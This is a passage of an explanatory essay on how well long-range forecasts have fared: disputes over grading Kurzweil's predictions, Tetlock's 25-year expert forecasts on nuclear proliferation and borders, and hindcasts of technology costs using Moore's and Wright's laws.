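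Luu objects to the 12% figure for 2019, which is the share of all individual ratings that were "true". If one instead averages the ratings for each statement, only 3 of the 105 round to "true". But averaging also lowers the share of "false", from 52% of individual ratings to 30% of statements (32 of 105). A statement's average falls near either end of the scale only when almost all the volunteers agree, so Luu's 3% measures consensus as much as accuracy.

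Even the number of predictions can be disputed. IEEE Spectrum's *Ray Kurzweil’s Slippery Futurism*, a 2010 article by the science journalist John Rennie, reports that Kurzweil had earlier counted 108 predictions in the book and claimed success for 102 of them, or 94%. The score depends on how a grader divides the text, because one false assumption can count as a single miss if a passage is graded as one long prediction, or as five misses if it is split into five short ones.

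### Three disputed predictions

Kurzweil wrote of 2009 that "cables are disappearing", and that printers, displays and microphones would connect wirelessly. He marked this correct because wireless equipment was spreading and he hadn't said that the cables would be gone. Luu marked it wrong because cables were still common even in 2022. They hardly disagree about the facts, but Luu takes "disappearing" to mean that the change is well advanced. Kurzweil takes it to mean only that the change is under way, so on his reading the prediction could hardly have failed.

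Kurzweil also predicted computers with high-resolution displays in sizes from rings, pins and credit cards up to a thin book. He called this essentially correct, citing small music players not much larger than a credit card. Luu judged that only the book-sized computers existed, and marked the whole prediction wrong because it joined the sizes with "and". A grader who gave partial credit would score it somewhere between the two.

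The third case is displays built into eyeglasses. Kurzweil marked his prediction of these correct because a few companies made them and some soldiers wore them, and he had said only that they would be "used". Luu replied that a few specialised users can't make the prediction a success, because pilots already had head-mounted displays in 1999.

IEEE Spectrum points out that these defences are inconsistent, because Kurzweil complains that critics read him too literally but relies on his exact wording when it helps him. His graders could be inconsistent too. In *Automating Arb's Big Three Report*, Jonny Spicer tested whether language models could find and score the predictions in one Asimov article as Arb had. Of the ten predictions that Spicer could match to Arb's, the model gave seven the same score, and it was generally harsher. One model found between 6 and 17 predictions in the article,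 depending on the run.

### Where Karnofsky and Luu part

Some of the gap between them comes from near misses, which Luu counts as misses and Karnofsky excludes from his percentages, along with ambiguous cases. If all of these counted as wrong, Asimov would fall to 35%, Clarke to 40% and Heinlein to 28%. Luu accepts that the three writers would still be well ahead of the futurists from Wikipedia's list.

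A forecaster's score can depend heavily on how near misses are graded. Grading as strictly as he could, the futurist Andy Hines reassessed the 100 innovations that Kahn and Wiener had forecast and found that 49% had clearly occurred, close to the result from Albright's panel. He judged another 25% to be near misses. Counting those as correct would raise the score to 74%.

Vagueness probably explains more of the gap, though Luu gives no rescored total for Arb's data. Arb marked as right a statement that the computer's power to foster creativity "may well be utilized to its fullest". Luu would have thrown it out because "may well" allows for either outcome. Karnofsky also sometimes had to choose how to interpret a prediction. In 1964 Clarke predicted that people would be able to conduct business from Tahiti or Bali as well as from London, perhaps within fifty years. Karnofsky assumes this refers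 to making a business call, which makes it correct. The prediction is much more doubtful if it means that people are just as productive when they work remotely.

Karnofsky and Luu also treat the difficulty of predictions differently. Karnofsky gives credit for boldness and calls Kurzweil's record somewhere between "mediocre" and "fine". Luu answers that bold predictions deserve credit only when they come true, and Kurzweil's hits tended to be safe ones, such as that the world economy would keep growing without a global collapse. Of Kurzweil's predictions for 2019, Armstrong's volunteers gave the best average mark to the one that a human underclass would still be an issue.

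Karnofsky and Luu ask different questions. Karnofsky asks whether thoughtful people, even if overconfident, can make interesting predictions with a reasonable chance of being right. He thinks today's AI forecasts deserve to be taken seriously even if nobody can tell whether they are more like Asimov's predictions or Heinlein's. Luu asks whether a reader can rely on what a futurist wrote. Arb's data support Karnofsky on the narrower point that people can sometimes describe a technology decades before it exists. But Karnofsky concedes that he has no clear benchmark for "fine", and a hit rate averaged over rockets, telephones and undersea mining is weak evidence about the chance that one unusual forecast about AI is right.

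### Selection by fame

Suppose 1,000 people each make ten predictions, and every prediction has a 30% chance of coming true. About eleven people will get seven or more right by luck. If the public remembers only those eleven, it will think futurists are right at least 70% of the time, but the eleven will average only three correct out of their next ten predictions.

Prolific futurists have a further advantage because they have more hits to quote. Luu points out that someone who is right 4% of the time can make 500 predictions and advertise 20 successes, and few people will look up the other 480. Futurists can also become famous for being wrong, and one reader of *Futurism’s Track Record* warned that choosing futurists unsystematically might favour those who were spectacularly wrong as well as those who were right.

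Karnofsky's method partly addresses this problem. He took the first three names that came up for "Big Three" and tried no other trio. But Arb could read only the nonfiction it found in digital form, and essays that people still share because they look prophetic may be easier to find. Luu's list of futurists has the advantage of being drawn up by someone else, though the people on it are still famous.

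### What separates the better predictors

Since everyone on that list did badly, Luu added some people remembered for better predictions. Steve Yegge, a programmer who worked at Amazon and Google, scored 4.5 out of 9 on his 2004 predictions about computing. The economist Bryan Caplan reported winning all 23 of his settled bets. Luu also admired internal Microsoft memos from the 1990s, including Bill Gates's on the internet, but gave them no percentage because they had no dates.

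According to Luu, the better predictors knew their subject in detail and studied their own mistakes. Yegge, for example, thought Luu had marked him too generously. The worse ones applied one or two big ideas, often exponential growth, to everything and rarely examined their failures. Dixon was roughly right that phone lines would get cheaper, but he concluded that homes would have a great many of them by 2005, even though he also expected mobile phones to spread quickly. Pessimists did no better. The biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted mass famine in the 1970s, and when it didn't come, he changed the text to "1970s and 1980s".

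This list of habits is sensible, but the evidence for it is weak. Luu chose the good predictors from memory, knowing how things had turned out, and admits that this could bias the comparison. Nine predictions are too few to say much about Yegge's accuracy, since a score of half could come from a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to three-quarters. His predictions were also mostly for the next five to ten years. Caplan mainly takes the cautious side of other people's rash bets, which is a good way to win but rarely gives early warning of a big change.

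Luu's own cases also include experts who failed. Microsoft's Steve Ballmer said the iPhone had no chance of gaining significant market share, though his information was as good as his predecessors'. Kaku interviewed more than 150 scientists for the book that scored 3%. Wise, using a much larger sample, found no link between accuracy and expertise in the field being forecast. Luu's stronger evidence is that Yegge kept being right after Luu first noticed him, which would not be expected from luck alone. Testing whether the habits matter would require rating many forecasters' knowledge before anyone knew the results.

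### Kurzweil's open forecasts

Two of Kurzweil's most famous dates have yet to arrive. He expects that by 2029 a computer will pass the Turing test, which requires a machine to be mistaken for a human in conversation. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he put the singularity in 2045.

The first prediction has unusually good resolution criteria because Kurzweil made a $20,000 bet on it with the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor in 2002, and the two negotiated detailed rules for the Turing test. Yet Kurzweil has argued for a looser standard. In a film he made, a computer fails the test in 2029 and passes in 2033. He accepts that Kapor would then win the money, but says his own vision of the future would still be "essentially correct".

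A strict grader could also object even if a machine passed the Turing test on time. According to IEEE Spectrum, Kurzweil expected researchers to achieve this by reverse engineering the human brain, but today's language models were developed in a different way. Luu notes that, under a strict reading, a prediction is wrong if the event happens through a different mechanism than the forecaster gave. A machine that passes the test might also be unable to do most of the intellectual work people do, so Kurzweil winning his bet with Kapor would not by itself establish that AGI had arrived. His 2045 date for the singularity is even harder to judge, because "singularity" has several meanings and the bet covers only the Turing test.

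## Expert probabilities checked after 25 years

Few of the forecasts discussed so far included probabilities. Philip Tetlock's long-running project, Expert Political Judgment, collected them from specialists in politics and economics. Most of its questions were about events one to five years ahead, but in 1988 and 1997 Tetlock also asked some people about events up to 25 years away. The last 25-year forecasts reached their end date in 2022, and Tetlock and colleagues published the scores in 2023.

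### Why bombs and borders

A fair test of long-range forecasting skill should exclude questions that nobody could answer, such as asking in 1997 who would be US president in 2022, and questions that anyone could answer, such as whether Iceland would build a nuclear weapon. Tetlock and colleagues therefore chose slow-moving outcomes, with between 5% and 25% of cases changing over 25 years. They compare the task to an engineer judging a house on a hillside. The engineer can't say when the house will slide, but knows that a steep slope and shallow foundations raise the risk.

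In 1988, 13 people each estimated the probability that each of 20 countries would declare itself a nuclear power within 5, 10 and 25 years, and did the same for terrorist groups as a single entry. In 1997, 34 people made the same estimates. The 1997 group also judged 40 possible border changes through war, negotiation or secession, such as a break-up of Canada or a change to the border between Russia and Ukraine.

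Tetlock relied on people's own word to classify them as experts and did not test their knowledge. In 1988, four of the 13 said they had spent a good part of their careers on nuclear weapons or proliferation. In the 1997 questionnaire, respondents were instructed to claim expertise only if they had written on the subject. Eleven of the 34 claimed expertise in proliferation and nine in borders. The rest were highly educated generalists.

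### The scores

Three candidates declared themselves nuclear powers: India and Pakistan, with tests in 1998, and North Korea, with a test in 2006. Nine of the 40 borders changed. The table gives average Brier scores (lower is better). The base rates were calculated in hindsight.

| Subject and horizon | Experts | Others | Base rate | "Nothing changes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proliferation, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
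| Proliferation, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Proliferation, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

On proliferation, experts averaged 0.034 across all horizons and the others 0.057. On borders, the experts did slightly worse, at 0.097 against 0.092, a difference that could easily be chance. Both groups still beat the base rate on borders, so they had some foresight, but specialising in the subject did not improve it.

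Both groups were well calibrated, and the proliferation experts were better mainly at distinguishing the countries where an event would happen from those where it wouldn't. In 25-year forecasts, the experts gave an average probability of 72% to events that happened and 9% to those that didn't, compared with 52% and 13% for the other forecasters. The experts weren't just raising more false alarms, since their forecasts above 50% were wrong 23% of the time, compared with 45% for the others.

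Error grew by about 0.002 per year of forecast horizon on proliferation and 0.005 on borders, so it grew 2.5 times as fast on borders. Because both figures are rounded to one digit, the true ratio could be anywhere from about 1.8 to 3.7. Some of the growth would occur even if forecasting skill stayed the same at longer horizons, because more countries change in 25 years than in five, and rare events tend to produce low Brier scores. For this reason, even the base-rate forecast for proliferation worsened from 0.02 to 0.10.

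A measure that avoids this problem is the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case that changes than to one that doesn't. Guessing would score 50%. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues report this measure in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism*, their reply to three commentaries on the study. Proliferation experts fell only from 98% at five years to 97% at 25, while the others fell from 93% to 89%. On borders, the figure fell from 86% to 75%.

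These scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Tetlock later helped run the Good Judgment Project, a tournament on short-range questions about world politics. Its ordinary forecasters did roughly as well as chance on this measure about a year ahead, according to results that Muehlhauser quotes. The generalists judging proliferation did far better over 25 years.

### How risk adds up over time

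The forecasters had to judge *cumulative risk*, the chance that something happens at least once within a period. Suppose its chance in a single year is f. The chance of a year without it is 1 − f, and the chance of T such years in a row is (1 − f)^T, provided that the years are independent. The chance of at least one occurrence is therefore

1 − (1 − f)^T

A 1% yearly risk of nuclear war would come to 63.4% over a century. People often get this wrong by adding the yearly risks, which gives 100%, or averaging them, which gives 1%. Over more than one period, adding always overstates the risk and averaging always understates it.

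Tetlock and colleagues compared the forecasts with this formula. Someone who gives an event a 20% chance over five years should give it 36% over ten years and 67% over 25, whereas adding the five-year probabilities would give 40% and 100%. The 10- and 25-year forecasts differed by an average of 8 percentage points from the formula's results and 10 points from the sums. People whose five-year estimates were 10% or higher usually raised them too little for the longer periods. The proliferation experts came closest to the formula.

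In the 1997 group's forecasts of nuclear war, the proliferation experts' short-term and long-term answers were more consistent with each other than the other forecasters' were. The experts gave an average probability of 11% that at least one nuclear weapon would be used in combat within 25 years, and 40% within 100 years. If the risk stays constant, 11% over 25 years implies 37% over a century, which is close to their 40%. The others gave 18% and 42%, but 18% over 25 years implies 55% over a century.

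However, it can be reasonable for an estimate to rise slowly as the forecast period gets longer. If someone thinks the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0% or 2%, the average is 1%, but the chance over a century is 43%, not the 63% that a constant 1% yearly risk would give. Disagreement within a group has the same effect on the group's averages, and the non-experts disagreed more about the 25-year risk. The response scale caused another problem because it went up in steps of 10 points. A forecaster who believed the risk was 4% over five years had to write zero and could then correctly write 20% for 25 years, but the formula gives zero for 25 years whenever the five-year answer is zero.

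No nuclear war had occurred by 2022, so the experts' lower estimates scored better. This is weak evidence that they understood the danger better. Even if the true risk had been 5% a year, there would have been a 28% chance of 25 years without a nuclear war. If one had broken out by 2007, the experts would have scored worse than the others.

The Forecasting Research Institute (2024) has since collected new forecasts on nuclear risk. The median probability of a nuclear catastrophe by 2045 was 5% among 110 experts and 1% among 41 "superforecasters", people with excellent records on short-range questions. This time the experts were more worried, and there could be no evidence about which group was right until 2045.

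### How much three countries can prove

Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge several weaknesses in the study. Few people expected anyone to show skill at 25 years, so the long-range questions were not a priority in the larger project. The samples were tiny, and forecasters spent about a minute on each country. Because of the coarse scale and the instruction to round small probabilities down, 65% of answers were zero. The rounding hardly affects the Brier scores, since someone who believed 4% and wrote zero improves their score by only 0.0016 if the event doesn't occur. Logarithmic scores are far more sensitive to zeros, so the researchers replaced every zero with 1% before calculating them.

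The small number of events limits the evidence even more than the small number of people. By the study's tests, the probability that luck alone would produce the experts' lead on proliferation is below one in 1,000. But those tests treat 126 combinations of candidate, starting year and horizon as separate observations. Only ten of these were cases of proliferation, and they came from just three countries, with five from Pakistan alone. Pakistan also tested nuclear weapons soon after India, in the same year. If both had waited until 1999, two of the ten cases would have counted as non-events. The lead may well be real, but the one in 1,000 figure overstates the evidence for it.

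### Radical sceptics and moderate meliorists

Tetlock and colleagues place the results between two schools of thought. *Radical sceptics* hold that small, unmeasurable events can change the course of history, so anyone who seems to foresee the distant future has been lucky. *Moderate meliorists* think some parts of the world are stable enough to forecast decades ahead, and skilled people can forecast them better than others.

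Tetlock's 2005 book on the project, also called *Expert Political Judgment*, could not have shown that experts do no better than chance beyond five years, though sceptics often cite it as proof of this. Muehlhauser notes that when it came out, only a few of the ten-year forecasts and none of the 25-year ones had come due, and its "long-term" results were mostly for three to five years. The book did find that experts struggled to beat people from other fields and had trouble beating base rates on matters such as changes of leader. Accuracy also fell toward chance by five years, but less than Muehlhauser had expected from hearing the sceptics' claim repeated.

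Tetlock helped to spread the stronger version. Farnam Street's *The truth is that prediction is hard, often impossible* quotes the claim, from an article he co-wrote, that most experts forecasting five years ahead do "only marginally better than dart-throwing chimps". Muehlhauser also quotes him as saying there is "no evidence that geopolitical or economic forecasters can predict anything ten years out", apart from the obvious and some lucky hits. It was fair to say there was no evidence while nobody had scored the long forecasts, but that didn't mean the experts had forecast badly.

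A sceptic could still object that the questions in the 2023 study were easy and covered a calm period. Any newspaper reader could have predicted, for example, that Sweden would not build a nuclear weapon. Tetlock and colleagues answer that the experts keep their lead when only the hard cases count, whether those are the three countries that tested nuclear weapons, the same three plus Iran, or a longer list that includes Iraq and Libya. The first check is weak evidence, because when every country in a set tested, whoever gave the highest probabilities scores best. The other two are more convincing because they include countries that did not test.

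The forecasts were also rescored as if history had gone differently. If Iran had acquired nuclear weapons, the experts' lead would have grown slightly, because they had given this a slightly higher probability than the other forecasters had. If the weapons had then spread to Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Libya, the experts' lead in Brier scores would have narrowed from 0.03 to 0.02.

To help the debate progress, Tetlock and colleagues want the two schools to design studies together and bet on the results. They suggest betting on the expert advantage divided by its standard deviation. Sceptics might predict zero beyond five years, give or take 0.1, and meliorists 0.2, give or take 0.15. The actual figure for proliferation was 0.40, which would count against the sceptics. For borders it was 0.08 in the non-experts' favour, which would fit the sceptics' prediction. Anyone who accepted both results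 would have to ask why the two subjects differ.

### Why expertise helped on one subject

The three commentators on the study take up that question. Treisman (2024), in *What is predictable?*, proposes "causal regularity", according to the reply. Expertise helps when causes are regular enough for experts to forecast events but not so regular that non-experts can too. Building a bomb has a fairly short list of requirements, while borders move for many local reasons. Treisman adds that a long horizon can sometimes make forecasting easier, as with the effect of economic development on democracy.

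In *Prediction in international relations is hard, sometimes*, Poast offers a simpler explanation. Nuclear programmes are technical, so a well-informed outsider will misread news about them and overestimate how easy a bomb is to build. Border disputes take less technical knowledge to understand and occur more often.

Solingen (2024), in *Nuclear cascades or more of the same?*, suggests that the generalists relied on neorealism, a theory popular at the time, which holds that states that feel threatened and can build a bomb eventually will. In their reply, Tetlock and colleagues test this on eight countries that would be likely proliferators under the theory, including Japan, Taiwan and Saudi Arabia. The generalists gave higher probabilities than the experts for six of them, which Tetlock and colleagues take as support. But the generalists also gave higher probabilities for the other 12 candidates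 that never declared, and their estimates for the three countries that did declare were about 20 points lower than the experts'. People who simply knew less would produce the same pattern, because all their estimates would stay closer to the middle.

Poast also doubts that yes-or-no forecasts should be what we score, since a good theory makes conditional predictions. In 1990 the political scientist John Mearsheimer predicted that Europe would return to large-scale war, but he assumed that NATO would dissolve. NATO expanded instead, and Poast concludes that the forecast was quite accurate. That conclusion is too generous, because the condition never came true and the forecast remains untested. Conditional forecasts may be more useful to a government choosing a policy, but many will never be scored because their conditions won't be met.

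### From a known weapon to an invention

The proliferation questions are the closest this study comes to technology, and they concern the spread of a weapon that already existed. By 1988, people knew that an atomic bomb was possible and roughly what it took to make one. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that four questions might reproduce most of the experts' judgment: whether a state has an active weapons programme, whether it sees a threat to its existence, whether allies could reassure it, and whether outside pressure could stop it. If nobody yet knows how to build a device, even a large research programme is weak evidence of when, or whether, the work will succeed.

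Governments also watch nuclear programmes closely. Good Authority, a political science site, reports that stricter inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency tended to produce better intelligence about them. In *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, Miller (2021) examined close to 200 American assessments of other countries' nuclear intentions from 1957 to 1966. Nearly 80% of the testable assessments were correct. They were highly inaccurate in the late 1950s but highly accurate in the 1960s, and Miller attributes the improvement to analysts learning from early failures. Someone forecasting a first-of-its-kind invention 25 years away has no earlier cases to learn from.

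The experts' success therefore gives some reason to trust specialists on questions such as which countries will adopt an existing reactor design, but much less reason to trust them on when a new kind of machine will first work. Border specialists had no advantage over generalists, even though they could start from a map of existing disputes.

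## Extrapolating trends in cost and performance

In the collections of old forecasts, extrapolations of measured trends were more accurate than expert opinion, but perhaps only because they were applied to easier subjects. A *hindcast* avoids this problem by testing several methods on the same subject. Researchers give each method only the data up to some past year, use it to forecast the following years, and compare the forecasts with what happened. This requires comparable data over many years, so most hindcasts of technology forecast the unit cost of a product, such as a kilogram of aluminium or a watt of solar capacity.

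### Moore's law and Wright's law

Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years. Researchers now use *Moore's law* more broadly, for any cost that falls exponentially with time:

p(t) = p₀e^(μt)

Here p₀ is the cost at the start, t is the number of years since then, and μ is the yearly rate of change. If μ is −0.10, the cost falls by about 10% a year.

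*Wright's law* comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplane manufacture. It relates cost to cumulative output, the number of units that manufacturers have ever made:

p = aZ^(−b)

An experience curve models unit cost as aZ^(−b), where Z is cumulative output and a and b are constants. Each doubling of Z multiplies the cost by 2^(−b). *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) estimated b at 0.38 for solar modules. Since 2^(−0.38) is about 0.77, each doubling of output was associated with a 23% fall in cost, a percentage known as the *learning rate*. At that rate, ten doublings would cut the cost by 93%.

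The two laws are hard to tell apart because cumulative output usually grows exponentially too. If it grows at a rate r, Wright's law becomes Moore's law with μ = −br. For solar modules r was 0.318, so Wright's law implies a μ of −0.38 × 0.318 = −0.121. Lafond and colleagues got the same figure by directly measuring how fast costs fell over time.

The following rates, calculated from their estimates, show how much products differ:

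| Product | Fall in cost per year | Time for cumulative output to double | Fall in cost per doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 39% | 1.2 years | 44% |
| Solar modules | 11% | 2.2 years | 23% |
| Wind turbines | 4% | 1.9 years | 5% |
| Primary aluminium | 2% | 7.5 years | 13% |
| Sodium | 1% | 58 years | 56% |

Sodium has the highest learning rate in the table, although its cost barely fell. Its output grew so slowly that even a small yearly drop in cost, whatever the reason, becomes a large drop per doubling of output. The data also cover only 16 years, far less than one doubling would take. A learning rate is therefore hard to interpret unless output has doubled at least a few times.

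### Rival laws on the same data

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, used hindcasts to test six laws on 62 products, from transistors to beer, with 10 to 39 years of data for each. Four of the laws were Moore's law, Wright's law, Wright's law with a one-year delay, and a law based on yearly output, in which costs fall because of larger-scale production. Of the other two, one combined yearly and cumulative output, and the other combined cumulative output and time.

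Wright's law gave the best forecasts, with Moore's law close behind. The law that combined cumulative output with time fitted the past well but forecast so erratically that Nagy and colleagues dropped it from the comparison. In a short data series, an extra variable can fit random variation that won't recur. Forecast errors varied about ten times as much between products as between laws.

Wright's law also had an advantage in the hindcasts, because it predicts cost from cumulative output and the hindcasts used the output that manufacturers actually reached. A real forecaster would have to predict that output too. Lafond and colleagues also treated future output as known when they tested 51 products, and Wright's law still did only slightly better than Moore's. If output is likely to keep growing as before, they consider Moore's law simpler and almost as accurate.

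Wright's law and Moore's law give different forecasts when someone can change output. If a government pays for factories that double production early, Wright's law implies that costs will fall sooner, while Moore's law implies no change. Nagy and colleagues couldn't determine which is right because they had too few products whose output had not grown exponentially. Lower costs may also increase output, since a cheaper product usually sells more. In that case, a 23% learning rate would overstate how much extra production lowers the cost.

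### How quickly the error grows

A predicted cost is much more useful with an estimate of how wrong it might be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, derived one by treating the logarithm of cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t)

Each year the log cost changes by the trend μ plus a random shock n(t), whose standard deviation is K. Shocks are permanent in this model, so if a shortage makes a product 15% more expensive this year, the forecasts for all later years also rise by 15%.

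To forecast the cost τ years ahead, one averages the last m yearly changes to estimate the trend, then extends that trend from today's cost. There are two sources of error:

- **Future shocks.** Each of the τ shocks still to come has variance K², so together they contribute K²τ.
- **A misjudged trend.** The average of m yearly changes has variance K²/m. Extending it over τ years multiplies the error by τ and the variance by τ², which contributes K²τ²/m.

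The expected squared error is the sum of the two:

K²(τ + τ²/m)

Suppose K is 0.15, about the value for solar modules, and a forecaster uses 15 yearly changes (16 years of data) to look 20 years ahead. The squared error is 0.0225 × (20 + 26.7) = 1.05, so one standard deviation is 1.02 in log cost. Since e^1.02 is about 2.8, the true cost has roughly a two-thirds chance of being within a factor of 2.8 of the forecast.

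If the trend is −0.10, the central forecast is 14% of today's cost, with a range of 5% to 38%. The forecaster can be fairly confident that the cost will fall by more than half, but not about how much more. A longer history would help only up to a point, because even if she knew the trend exactly, future shocks alone would leave the forecast uncertain by a factor of about 2.0.

The formula also shows when extrapolating a trend should beat assuming no change. A no-change forecast avoids the error in estimating the trend but misses the trend itself, so its expected squared error is K²τ + μ²τ². Extrapolation does better if the absolute value of the trend exceeds K/√m. With 15 yearly changes, this threshold is 0.039 for solar modules, well below their trend of 0.10. For primary aluminium, with a K of 0.08 and a trend of 0.02, the threshold is 0.021, so extrapolation should do about as well as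 assuming no change at any forecast horizon.

Farmer and Lafond checked their formula with 6,391 hindcasts of 53 technologies, at horizons of up to 20 years. They used only five yearly changes for each forecast, so even short series provided many tests. Errors grew with the horizon about as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. To account for this, they allowed the shocks in neighbouring years to be correlated. With the correlation that best matched the errors, the factor of 2.8 in the example rises to about 4, and the range widens to 3–54% of today's cost.

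Farmer and Lafond chose the strength of the correlation to make the corrected formula fit the data, so the match is weaker evidence for the formula than it would otherwise be. When they estimated the correlation from the individual cost series, they got a much lower value, which did not fit the errors. The match is still some evidence for the formula, because one adjustable number could easily have failed to fit the errors at all 20 horizons. Errors also shrank when Farmer and Lafond used more past data, as they should if trends are fairly stable.

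The choice of technologies is a more serious weakness. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and petrol. They made this choice using the whole series, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The hindcasts therefore measure how far costs stray from trend among technologies whose costs did fall, not how often a promising technology stops getting cheaper. The sample is also narrow, since 39 of the 53 remaining technologies are chemicals, and much of the chemical data comes from a book published in 1972.

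### Models against experts

*Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts* (Meng et al., 2021) checks expert and trend-based forecasts for the same six energy technologies against actual costs in 2019. The trend-based forecasts apply Moore's law and Wright's law using only earlier data.

The models' ranges from the 5th to the 95th percentile contained the actual cost much more often than the experts' ranges did. This could be just because the models' ranges were wider, but their median forecasts were also closer to the actual cost for five of the six technologies, according to *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* by CMCC, a research centre involved in the study. *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* (Savage, Davis and colleagues, 2021) reports that reviews of past forecasts often find the same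 overconfidence among experts.

The comparison is small, and its longest horizon was ten years, which barely counts as long-range forecasting. The six technologies were also not independent, since policies favouring clean energy could lower the cost of several at once. CMCC reports that the researchers warned against concluding that models beat experts in most cases.

Experts and models also both overestimated 2019 costs for five of the six technologies. Meng and colleagues think this was because policy and market forces had changed the whole energy sector. A model fitted to data from earlier years could not have included such a change, and the experts did not foresee its full effect either.

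### How solar forecasts have fared

Solar power has been the most prominent test of these methods. Module prices fell by about 10% a year from 1980, but rose for a time in the 2000s as materials became more expensive. In a 2013 paper, Nagy and colleagues still based their forecast on the long-run trend, and reported that industry experts also expected the rise to be brief.

Solar costs then fell even faster than before. Energy-economy models had, on average, assumed a fall of 2.6% a year between 2010 and 2020. *Empirically grounded technology forecasts and the energy transition* (Way, Ives and colleagues, 2022) put the actual rate at about 15%. After ten years, a 2.6% yearly fall leaves 77% of the original cost, and a 15% yearly fall leaves 20%. Extending the 10% yearly fall in module prices would have given 35%, which is still too high but much closer.

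Forecasts for batteries show a similar error. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* (2025) cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts about electric trucks, which suggested that battery packs would cost around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Packs reached that price in 2024. *Clean technology cost projections*, a dataset published in 2025, describes many projections for solar power and batteries as still too pessimistic.

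Extrapolating output worked much less well than extrapolating cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and that, if this continued, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. Solar power is still far short of that share. They offered the figure as a simple illustration and warned that output strays from an exponential trend more than cost does. They also pointed out that a similar forecast for nuclear power in 1980 would have been far too optimistic.

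Their main solar forecast is for 2030, so it can't be checked yet. They gave only a 5% chance that modules would cost as much then as in 2013, when the price was $0.82 per watt. Extending the trend gives a central forecast of about $0.15 per watt.

Way and colleagues used probabilistic cost forecasts of this kind, with a method backtested on more than 50 technologies, to compare three futures for the world's energy system. They found that a rapid move to clean energy would probably save trillions of dollars compared with continued reliance on fossil fuels, even without counting climate damage. Fossil fuel costs have not fallen comparably, and coal costs about as much as it did in 1890, adjusted for inflation.

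That result depends on Wright's law being causal. In the rapid scenario, the world builds solar panels and batteries sooner, and their costs fall as a result. The hindcasts support the forecasts of cost at a given output, but they don't show that a deliberate push to raise output would lower costs as fast.

### The timing of single advances

A long-run trend can hide very uneven progress. In *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (October 2026), M'Hamdi and Jeong examined 1.74 million product records from the catalogues of two electronic component distributors. They tracked performance measures such as the clock speed of memory chips. For each measure, they defined the frontier as the highest level reached by the top 1% of any year's products to date. They counted a rise of more than about 26% in the frontier as an "advance".

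For 29 measures that M'Hamdi and Jeong chose by hand, 49 of the 63 runs of advances lasted only one year. This is partly because they define the frontier as the best level so far, which stays flat in any year when new products don't beat it.

They then tested whether two models could have predicted these advances. One used four facts about the frontier's history, such as how much it had moved recently and how long ago it had last advanced. The other added 20 indicators of the wider market, including competition between manufacturers, growth in the number of products and changes in typical products. Each model made 2,393 test predictions for 2005 to 2023, covering 204 measures and using only data from earlier years.

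The extra indicators made the forecasts worse. In 15 of the 19 years, the larger model was worse than the simpler one at ranking measures that would advance above those that wouldn't. It was also overconfident. Measures it gave a 20–30% chance of advancing did so only 11% of the time. Its Brier score was 0.105, worse than the simpler model's 0.098.

Even the simpler model showed little skill by that score. Advances occurred in 262 of the 2,393 cases, so giving every case an 11% chance would have scored 0.0975. Nobody could have known that exact rate beforehand, but a model with predictive skill should score clearly better.

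This is consistent with the hindcasts of cost, because in a random walk with drift, the next year's shock is unpredictable even though the average change over many years can be fairly steady. The study suggests that knowing more about the products on sale is not enough to predict when the next jump will come. There might still be better indicators, such as sales figures or transaction prices, which the catalogues did not contain and which might show where demand was building.

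### What a cost curve leaves out

Trend extrapolation needs an existing technology with a measured history. The solar price series that Farmer and Lafond extrapolated begins in 1980, 22 years after the first practical use of solar cells, on a satellite. A forecaster in 1950 would have had no prices to extrapolate and could not have used this method to predict that such cells were coming.

Researchers can partly avoid this problem for technologies that exist but are still new. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method that Sievert and colleagues published in 2024. They ask experts how complex a design is and how much each installation must be customised, rather than asking them to predict costs. They then assign the learning rates of older technologies with similar features. In checks on solar power, onshore wind and concentrated solar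 power, 83–100% of the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs.

*The structure of technological learning* (2026), which examines machines that make hydrogen from water, finds that projections can differ substantially even with the same learning rate. One reason is that forecasters must decide whether experience with one design or in one region lowers costs for others. Learning rates also don't help forecasters with inventions that nobody has made yet.

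A trend can also change. Nagy and colleagues note that information technologies have improved faster than exponentially over long periods, so Moore's law may be a good approximation only over shorter periods. Unit cost also does not capture quality. A modern transistor does far more than an early one, so its price alone understates the improvement.

Cost trends are least useful for predicting social effects, which are usually what people want to know about. *From Sputnik to Starship* (2026) applies Wright's law to space launch and projects that the cost of putting a kilogram into orbit will fall from about $3,800 today to $300 in 2040, if the mass launched keeps growing by 13.3% a year. Predicting whether people will live in space by then would also require knowing what they would do there and who would pay for it. Even adoption is hard to predict from cost. *Probabilities of reaching required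 diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries* (2025) describes the spread of solar panels, heat pumps and electric cars as particularly hard to project, because it depends on many non-technical factors that differ between countries.

A defender of the method can reply that planners mostly choose between existing technologies. A power company deciding what to build for the next 30 years needs to know whether solar power is likely to undercut its present plants, and has little use for a guess about an unknown energy source. Farmer and Lafond show how to estimate that likelihood. If solar modules start at three times the cost of a rival whose cost stays flat, and solar's trend is −0.10, the central forecasts cross after 11 years, when the chance that solar is cheaper is 50%. After 20 years, the chance is nearly 80%, if the forecast is based on 33 past yearly changes and allows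 for the larger errors found in the hindcasts.

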